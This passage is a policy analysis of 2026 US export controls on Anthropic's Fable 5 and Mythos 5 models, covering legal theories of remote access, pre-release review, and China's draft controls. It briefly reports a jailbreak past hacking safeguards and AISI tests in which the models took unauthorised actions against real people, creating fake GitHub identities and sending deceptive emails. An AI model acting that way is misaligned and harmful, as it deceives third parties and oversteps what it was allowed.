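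Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. The greater commercial harm is to buyers' confidence in the next model. The Trump administration has a programme to promote exports of American AI, but foreign buyers now know that the US government can remove a product overnight by a private letter. Allied governments drew similar conclusions about depending on American models. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, as saying the order showed that the export programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers.

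The government can cite a better classifier, Anthropic's commitments and a warning to other companies as benefits to weigh against these harms. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in the president's executive order of 2 June. This warning may be the cutoff order's most lasting benefit, but it gives the government bargaining power over American companies and has little to do with denying anything to China. On the public evidence, the cutoff order does not meet the Cost premise. A voluntary suspension of Fable 5 for everyone while Anthropic fixed the bypass would have achieved as much for security without singling out foreigners, though officials say they asked Anthropic for this and it refused.

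### AI research was not among the reasons

No official is on record citing the models' ability to do AI research as a reason for the order. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. Sacks and the anonymous officials talked about hacking and Anthropic's attitude, and Kessler spoke of the risks of dissemination in general. Kessler's written statement for the July hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), has "the AI Arms Race" in its title but mentions neither Anthropic nor models that do AI research. Its largest proposed budget increase is for enforcing the export laws.

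The closest thing to such a reason came from an unnamed source. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might reverse-engineer or distil it. Distillation would help a Chinese laboratory build a better model, so this is a concern about a rival's AI development, but the same concern about copying would apply to a model that was useless at research. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it blocks its products inside China.

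An order justified by the models' usefulness for AI research would have needed a different design. The jailbreak would have been irrelevant, because a foreign laboratory can ask for help with training code without bypassing the hacking safeguards. The government would also have had to exempt Anthropic's foreign researchers from the start, because barring them from the company's best model slows the American research the order would be meant to protect.

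## Whether using a model from abroad is an export

When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server, usually in the United States, and only the answer goes to Canada. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June 2026 required a licence for this, as if Anthropic were shipping the model itself. The Commerce Department has power over exports, re-exports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, so it could lawfully restrict Anthropic's customers only if letting somebody use a model counts as one of these. No court has ruled on this, and the department's earlier advice suggests that it does not.

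### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1), which is part of the Export Control Reform Act, and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Section 4817 lets Commerce impose interim controls, such as an is-informed letter, on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But under the U.S. Code, this power applies to technology that the government has "identified" through an interagency process that includes public comment. Anthropic released the models on a Tuesday and received the letter that Friday, which left no time for public comment on them. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. Commerce could reply that it named artificial intelligence as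 a candidate for control in a 2018 public notice. In that notice, though, Commerce listed broad fields of research and asked the public which technologies within them mattered.

Section 744.22(b) is easier to use because it has no such process. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for any item under the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services. Those countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few under the strictest American controls, such as Iran and North Korea. Given what the models could reportedly do, the law firm Mayer Brown thought the public record gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm found no precedent for using this section to require a licence for every foreign person.

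Lutnick's order also covered people with no connection to those countries. It cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The best argument for a worldwide rule is that a Chinese spy can open an account from anywhere, but the letter did not restrict Americans at home, and a spy who can pass for a Canadian can probably pass for an American too.

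Even if both grounds are sound, they cover only exports, re-exports and transfers, so Commerce still had to identify what Anthropic was exporting.

### Weights

Congress's definition of "technology" covers information "in tangible or intangible form" if it is "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item. BIS's regulations use "required" in place of "necessary". The regulations also list "models" as a form that technology can take, but Mayer Brown traced that word to at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to an AI model.

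Weights fit this definition well. If Anthropic sent the weights of Fable 5 to a company in Paris, few lawyers would doubt that this was an export.

The Diffusion Rule's control on weights was still legally in force in June, although Harvard Law Review thought Commerce could not use it because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule. The control did not cover remote access, however. Lutnick instead imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name, and Mayer Brown believes this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology.

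### Dangerous answers

Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answer can itself count as technology. If so, Commerce might control the answers instead. This would avoid the question of whether the user received anything, because the answer appears on the user's screen.

BIS already controls some hacking tools under a rule of October 2021, which carried out a 2013 agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls. The rule concerns "intrusion software", which roughly means software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections so that it can take or change data or run an outsider's commands. BIS controls the systems that create, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. An explanation of how to develop intrusion software may therefore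 need a licence even when the finished software does not.

BIS left out technology that people share to report flaws or respond to attacks. Security researchers had protested that a 2015 draft would cover their ordinary work. The controls also depend on the country and the purpose. Exports to Canada generally need no licence. Exporters can usually rely on an exception for customers in a country like France, unless they know the customer will use the item on somebody's systems without permission.

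The June letter was far broader than this. Lutnick did not specify any type of answer or say which controlled items the models could help someone build. If a Canadian lawyer had asked Fable 5 to shorten a contract, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it reply.

Amazon's technique is also an awkward example for this theory. Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which sounds more like the defensive work that BIS exempted than like developing intrusion software. (The exploit code that the model wrote in one case is harder to classify.)

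A control on answers could still justify a wider ban if Anthropic had no reliable way of blocking dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend the order as a precaution against safeguards that did not work. The case would then depend on how well the classifiers performed, which the two sides disputed.

### Any use of the running model

The broadest theory is that Anthropic exports a model whenever a foreigner uses it. This matches the letter best and the earlier law worst.

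In 2009, BIS advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. In 2011, it advised that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintained its systems. In 2014, it concluded that a seller was not exporting a program when customers ran it on the seller's machines without downloading it. Mayer Brown noted that companies rely widely on these advisory opinions and that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

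BIS can change its advisory opinion, which is not a statute, but the regulations also pose problems for the theory. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review pointed to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, source code or design. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

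Commerce's best reply is probably that enough use can transfer much of what makes a model valuable through distillation. Harvard Law Review answered by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release of the source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with Fable 5 a release of the model.

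The comparison is good but not perfect, because distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code. Still, the danger of distillation comes from laboratories that send questions in bulk. That danger could justify limiting their accounts, but it does not make one person's question an export.

The Treasury can restrict cloud services more easily under American sanctions law, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some of them. But those powers come from a different statute, which protects the exchange of "informational materials" and has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review doubted that Commerce could simply copy the Treasury's approach.

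### Three people under the letter

The operative sentence, which Bloomberg published, required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It could apply to a person because of their location or their nationality. Anthropic, not the user, would have had to apply for the licence.

For comparison, suppose that the letter had been valid but that "export" had kept the meaning it had in BIS's earlier advice:

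| Person | Licence under the letter? | Licence under the older reading? |
|---|---|---|
| French engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco | Yes, as a foreign person | Only to work with the weights or other underlying technology, not to use the model |
| American customer in Paris | Yes, because France is a foreign destination | No |
| Canadian customer in Toronto | Yes, on both grounds | No |

Of the three, only the engineer might have needed a licence on either reading, assuming the engineer is on a work visa and is not a permanent resident. An engineer who studies the weights receives the technology in a way that a customer never does. Without the letter, Anthropic would not have needed a licence even to let the engineer study the weights, because of the Diffusion Rule's exemption for permanent employees.

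Lutnick's second letter, of 26 June, confirms that he meant to cover staff who merely used the models. He referred to "deemed exports" when he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Most of them would not have needed the exemption if using the model had never been a deemed export.

Anthropic's description of the order and Lutnick's own wording treat the American in Paris differently. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", which would leave this customer free to use Fable 5. Lutnick's wording would bar the customer from using it in Paris, but not after returning to the United States. The difference had no practical effect during the shutdown, but it could matter next time. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect customers' nationality. A company that can separate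 its customers needs to know whether to do so by nationality or by location.

The existing controls on hacking tools would have restricted the Canadian less. Under them, Anthropic would not normally have needed a licence to send Fable 5's answer to Toronto, even if it had explained how to develop intrusion software.

### The Legion lawsuit

A customer brought the only known court case over the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction against it in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying competitors would move ahead while it waited.

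The complaint argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). This was a sensible argument because the act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore generally has to show that Commerce went beyond its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

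According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion said that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. That is probably true, but section 744.22(b) applies to any item under the EAR, whether or not it has its own entry on the control list. Legion also argued that the models and their answers were protected informational materials, but that protection comes from sanctions law, not from the statute Lutnick had cited. Its claim that remote use is not an export was much stronger, because BIS had said much the same for years.

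The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, its lawyers reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic was not a party and did not challenge the order in court.

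A similar letter could easily escape review in the same way. The company that receives it has good reason to negotiate, as HSF Kramer advises others to consider doing, and an order that lasts 18 days may end before a judge can hear a customer's case.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle much of the question by adding remote access to the activities that Commerce can license and penalise, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

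The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If the Secretary made that finding about Fable 5, Commerce could require a licence for the Canadian in Toronto. It could also require one for the French engineer if the servers were not in the engineer's office. The American in Paris would be free to use the model, because the definition covers only foreigners.

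The House bill was written mainly with rented chips in mind, but its language is broad enough to cover finished models, while the Senate version's may not be. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version in December 2025 to cover controlled technology that foreigners reach through "cloud infrastructure", according to the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The think tank IAPS considers the bill's definition of that term too narrow.

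An earlier bill passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving Commerce such sweeping power over an international service. The current House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still pending when Lutnick lifted the June order, and there is no public record of a Senate vote since. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

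Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. This is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt, and IAPS describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority. Commerce's advisory opinions are better evidence against the June letter than the bill, which only one chamber has passed. BIS issued its November rule on renting American chips from abroad without waiting for the bill.

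The House bill would require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access, including the risk they address and their likely economic effect. Because this duty applies to regulations, a letter to one company might not trigger it.

### Government by private letter

Even if Commerce clearly had power over remote access, it would still be an open question whether it should use that power through private letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that is-informed letters to chip companies have usually concerned particular customers in China. The June letter was unusual because it covered every foreigner.

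The argument for a private letter is speed, since writing a rule and inviting comments can take months and an attacker with a working jailbreak needs only days. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, acknowledged that a government cannot "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. Secrecy can also help, because a public notice might alert attackers to a bypass before the developer has closed it.

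This argument is strongest for model weights, because nobody can take them back once they are sent abroad. Anthropic can cut off a remote user at any moment, so a delay of a few days does not permanently give away the model. But the delay might still allow a break-in that does irreversible damage, which is a fair reason to act quickly on good evidence.

Critics reply that the need to act quickly does not justify acting without a standard. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone, according to S&P Global (2026). Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before funding more enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national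 security".

Critics had reason in June to worry about favouritism. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic for labelling the company a supply-chain risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, but if he had published a standard, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each met it.

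The lack of a standard also left Anthropic unsure what it had to prove. Hoefer distinguished between restricting a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and restricting it because it has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could find the same flaws would be a very good defence under the first approach but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer noted that the second is easier to administer, because officials do not have to track what every other model can do, and worried that they might drift towards it one case at a time.

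Commerce had an option besides a secret letter or months of rule-making. Mayer Brown pointed to 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that automates the analysis of satellite images. That control took effect the day BIS published it and applied to every company with such software, and the public could comment afterwards. To use the category for AI models, BIS would have to describe the worrying ability precisely enough for a developer to test for it, which is difficult. A private letter, preferably with an expiry date, could cover the days or weeks this takes.

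## Government review before release, and early access for chosen partners

The US government can keep a model from foreigners for a while without using export controls, by asking the developer to release it first to a short list of customers that excludes them. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a procedure for doing this. Developers may show the government a model before release and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get early access.

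### What the executive order covers

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. Chatham House mentioned reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, so the agency that judges how dangerous these models are may also want to use them.

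Officials also had to design a voluntary framework in the same 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Trump set no other criteria for choosing them. He did not exclude foreigners, but the defenders he told officials to help were American, such as federal agencies, rural hospitals and community banks.

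The text puts the 30 days before the release to partners, though some summaries, including HSF Kramer's, describe them as a period before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. If the government took all 30 days and partners then had the model to themselves for 13 days, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, ordinary customers would get it 43 days after the government did. The added delay would be smaller if the developer was still doing its own tests during the review.

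The tests cover only hacking, and the order does not mention AI research. A model that could do much of the work of building its successor would not count as a covered frontier model if it was mediocre at breaking into computers. Today's best general models tend to be good at both, so the NSA will probably identify most of them as covered anyway. But nobody in the government has to assess how much a model would speed up a rival's research.

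### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework in early August and went through it with the large AI companies on 4 August, but the White House decided not to publish it. The threshold for covered models is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people at the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, that it covers only closed-source models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but that it does not clearly define the last two conditions. Nolan (2026) observed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that excluding open-weight models exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review was unlikely to cover those releases anyway, since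 Alibaba or DeepSeek would have no reason to take part.

During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. These requirements could slow research at a laboratory that uses its newest model for that work, which would undermine the export restriction's aim of keeping American research ahead. The limit on employees may turn out to be loose, however.

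### OpenAI's staged release

The government used a list of partners before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by Sol. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. It did not name them or give their nationalities.

The Next Web (2026) went further and reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each of them. That would make the arrangement very close to a licence, whereas if OpenAI only shared the list, officials just had a chance to object.

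OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". It had accepted the request because it thought doing so was the surest way to get a wide release within weeks. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

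The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the models further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, cited a source as saying that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release it. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models.

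Fortune (2026) described the purpose as keeping advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states. The staged release did that for 13 days, but it also kept the models from nearly all Americans. It was less disruptive than the June order because OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product people were already using, but it gave defenders a very short head start.

### How later models reached foreign customers

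Once the export controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a bank in Frankfurt, but it was still working with the government to extend access to its foreign partners.

The next version launched the same way. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences. The technology site tbreak found that customers in the United Arab Emirates could buy Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, and Anthropic was again discussing wider access with the government.

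OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and within days to paying customers and software developers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI also advertised the model abroad, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a Lithuanian version. This suggests that there was no general ban on foreigners using the ordinary product, but it doesn't show who the trusted testers were.

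Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through its verification programmes. The invitation described applicants by their work, not their nationality, so it looks more open than the terms for Mythos 5.1, but it doesn't prove that foreign applicants are accepted on equal terms.

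| Model | First offered | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Partners known to the government |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | All customers |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Selected American organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Daybreak Access members, then paying customers |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | All customers |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Organisations that pass verification |

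Anthropic has since offered Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through an Amazon cloud service that US citizens operate, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (30 November 2026). The teams can use it there with data subject to the export rules for military goods. These conditions apply only to that service, not to the model everywhere.

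The clearest limit on foreign access after June was therefore on Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Restricting Mythos is more sensible than the June order's blanket ban, because it has few enough users to vet. Vetting would also let Anthropic admit a trustworthy French hospital and turn away a suspicious American company, which a rule based on nationality cannot do.

### How voluntary the review is

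Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. But it leaves intact every power that agencies have under other laws, including the is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler gave a reminder of these powers in July, when he said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has "tools at our disposal" for developers that stay out of the review.

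HSF Kramer calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'" for this reason. To see why a company would agree to it, suppose a month's review costs a developer $50 million in delayed sales and a sudden shutdown would cost $1 billion (both figures are invented). The review is then worth accepting if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than 5 percentage points. Officials don't have to threaten developers to get them to agree, because every developer saw what happened to Fable 5.

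However, taking part does not guarantee that a developer will avoid government action. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and still received the June letter. A developer might reasonably conclude that good relations with officials matter more than following the procedure, particularly when it cannot read the classified threshold.

The White House can fairly reply that nobody has punished a company solely for refusing a review. But no leading developer is publicly known to have refused outright, so the claim that the system is voluntary has never really been tested.

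For a customer abroad, an informal arrangement is in some ways worse than an export control. A customer can try to challenge an is-informed letter in court, as Legion LegalTech did, but a Canadian company that can't get Mythos 5.1 has no government decision to challenge. Officials can say Anthropic made the choice, and the company can say it is coordinating with them.

### What allies got

By early June, Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The expansion partly addressed the objection that Glasswing's launch partners were all American. The June order then shut out foreign members for longer than American ones.

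Chatham House reported that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost this access within days because of the order. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, and Chatham House expected such talk to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries inside the scheme and those outside it. When the White House finished its own framework in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

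The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did better, although the June order had interrupted its work too. By July it was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with important cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan reported that during these tests the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The tests produced information about American models that American officials also needed. They also showed that giving a trusted ally a model without safeguards is risky even if the ally has no bad intentions.

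AISI's access helps Britain understand the models, but it does not repair software in British hospitals. In Glasswing, defenders used the model themselves. Anthropic says some members reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight systems, with code in 138 repositories, in twelve days. A foreign company that has to wait for access goes without this kind of help while attackers may be getting better tools.

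These experiences have strengthened the case for countries to have AI of their own. Nolan's newsletter linked to an article about whether the French company Mistral could counter a threat to Europe's "AI sovereignty". Chatham House wants middle powers to work together on building AI with limited resources. HSF Kramer advises businesses to plan for the sudden loss of an American model they depend on. Independence would be a permanent expense because a frontier model, unlike Europe's satellite navigation system, needs replacing within months.

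### Proposals for a statutory process

Critics of the current arrangement disagree about whether to regulate more or less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook only the companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge. She co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework.

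Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made his own proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, shortly before the company released Fable 5. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they may fly. Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted this power limited to the four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

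The proposal fills the gap in Trump's order by testing for AI research ability, but only because that ability could bring on other dangers sooner. It uses compute only to choose which models to test, not which to withhold. A blocked release would affect Americans and foreigners alike, so the proposal is product safety law, not export control. Anthropic would be among the companies best able to afford the tests, which is a reason to check whether the threshold protects smaller developers.

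Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, concentrated on what the government should do when someone finds a problem. Martijn Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. He wants Congress to create an independent agency, with CAISI as its technical core, and to give the government a new emergency power that the courts can review. The agency would match the remedy to the problem:

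| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access, more logging |
| High-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them |
| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order and classified review |

New models would get a 30-day review before release. After an urgent report, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. The agency would have to give written findings within 30 days, and the order would lapse if it missed a deadline. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers spend months testing their models, because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against tests it had already done.

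In June, Anthropic would have put Amazon's jailbreak in the first row of the table, and the order's defenders would have put it in the third. Under Rasser's plan, an independent body would have decided which classification was right by about 14 June, three days after Amazon's chief executive raised the alarm. A temporary order could have lasted until mid-July, longer than the actual order did, but officials would have had to justify it in writing.

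CAISI lacks the staff and money to do this today. Rasser put its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cited an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year, which is much less than the cost of shutting down a major commercial model even once.

Rasser also asks why allies would join an American system when they are "routing around the United States for a reason". He answers that they already depend on American models and could learn more about them inside the system than on their own. He would start with the ten governments in an existing network of AI testing bodies and have them recognise one another's security evaluations. Common test standards would follow, and common export controls would come only much later. Britain has the most to contribute, because AISI already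 tests American models. For countries without a strong testing body, recognition would be worth much less unless their defenders also got access to the models.

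## China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. Twenty-three concern AI, covering large models, agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves), computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 are in biomedicine and solar power. The draft restricts some models because of their size or rank and some technologies because they help with hacking, but leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models over the internet.

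The catalogue has a prohibited list of technologies that companies may not export and a restricted list of those they may export with a licence. For a restricted technology, China's regulations on technology trade also require a company to get approval before it begins serious negotiations with a foreign buyer. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list.

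### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

The announcement, in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), invited the public to comment on the proposed new entries until 15 November and set no date for the final catalogue. But it required companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including those already under way, from the day of publication until the revised catalogue takes effect.

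A company has to register in four situations:

- it transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity;
- the Ministry of Commerce tells it to register, by a notice or in some other way.

The last of these resembles the American is-informed letter, but it can only require a company to register. To do so, the company must name the recipient and the destination country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the sale. The announcement does not require the company to wait for approval, so until the catalogue is final, it requires only registration even for technologies that the ministries intend to ban. Other Chinese laws may still forbid the sale.

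The ministry's spokesperson said registration would show the demand for these exports and guard against risks, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Registration also gives Beijing a list of pending deals before it settles the final terms.

Chinese companies received a public text that included numbers, whereas Anthropic had received a private letter in June. DIGITIMES similarly expected Chinese companies expanding abroad to face more clearly defined restrictions (*China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026).

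### Three tests for a large model

The draft would restrict a large model if its developer used 10^26 operations to train it, if it has two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the top ten in the world. The United States used the same figure of 10^26 operations in its January 2025 rule on model weights.

The test based on parameters probably matters more for Chinese developers than the one based on compute, because many of their models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens (all invented figures). By the usual formula, training takes:

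6 × 5 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, so the American rule would not have covered this model. The Chinese draft would restrict it for its size, assuming that officials count all parameters, as companies do in their advertising. Two well-known Chinese models already exceed the draft's size threshold. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 3.5 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*.

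The ranking test is the only one of the three based on how well a model performs. It can catch a small, efficient model that the other two would miss, and it adjusts automatically as the field advances. But a model's rank also depends on what everyone else releases. If three American companies each release a better model, a Chinese model in eighth place drops to eleventh, and a licence requirement could lapse even though the model is just as useful to a foreign buyer. A general ranking is also a poor measure of a model's ability in hacking or AI research, as is the average of benchmarks in the American rule.

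Models that their developers have already released openly are outside the draft, whatever their size. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that developers who open a restricted model in future can get an automatic licence. Three invented models show how these rules fit together, if the ministries adopt the draft unchanged:

| Invented model | Test it meets | Sending the weights to a buyer abroad |
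|---|---|---|
| Private, four trillion parameters | Size | Needs a licence |
| Private, 200 billion parameters, eighth in the world | Ranking | Needs a licence |
| Three trillion parameters, published openly in July 2026 | Size, but already public | No licence needed |

The first model would move to the prohibited list if its developer had trained it on China's "core data". Chinese law uses this term for data that bear on national security, critical parts of the economy or other major public interests. The third model would stay exempt, but a much-improved private version of it presumably would not, because the improvements would never have been public.

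The exemption for published models is easy to defend, since nobody can recall them. The automatic licence for models published later leaves the same gap as the American rule of January 2025, since publishing the weights for everyone would be easier than selling them to one foreign bank. The Chinese version at least makes the developer file an application, so officials would learn of a release beforehand and could perhaps discourage it. Whether China's best models stay downloadable depends on how officials use that advance notice.

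### Agents and hacking tools

According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the prohibited list covers high-performing agents intended specially or mainly for highly sensitive settings, such as critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government work. An agent for booking holidays would not be covered, however well it performed. This item protects China's own sensitive systems, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained the agent running a Chinese power grid could study it for weaknesses.

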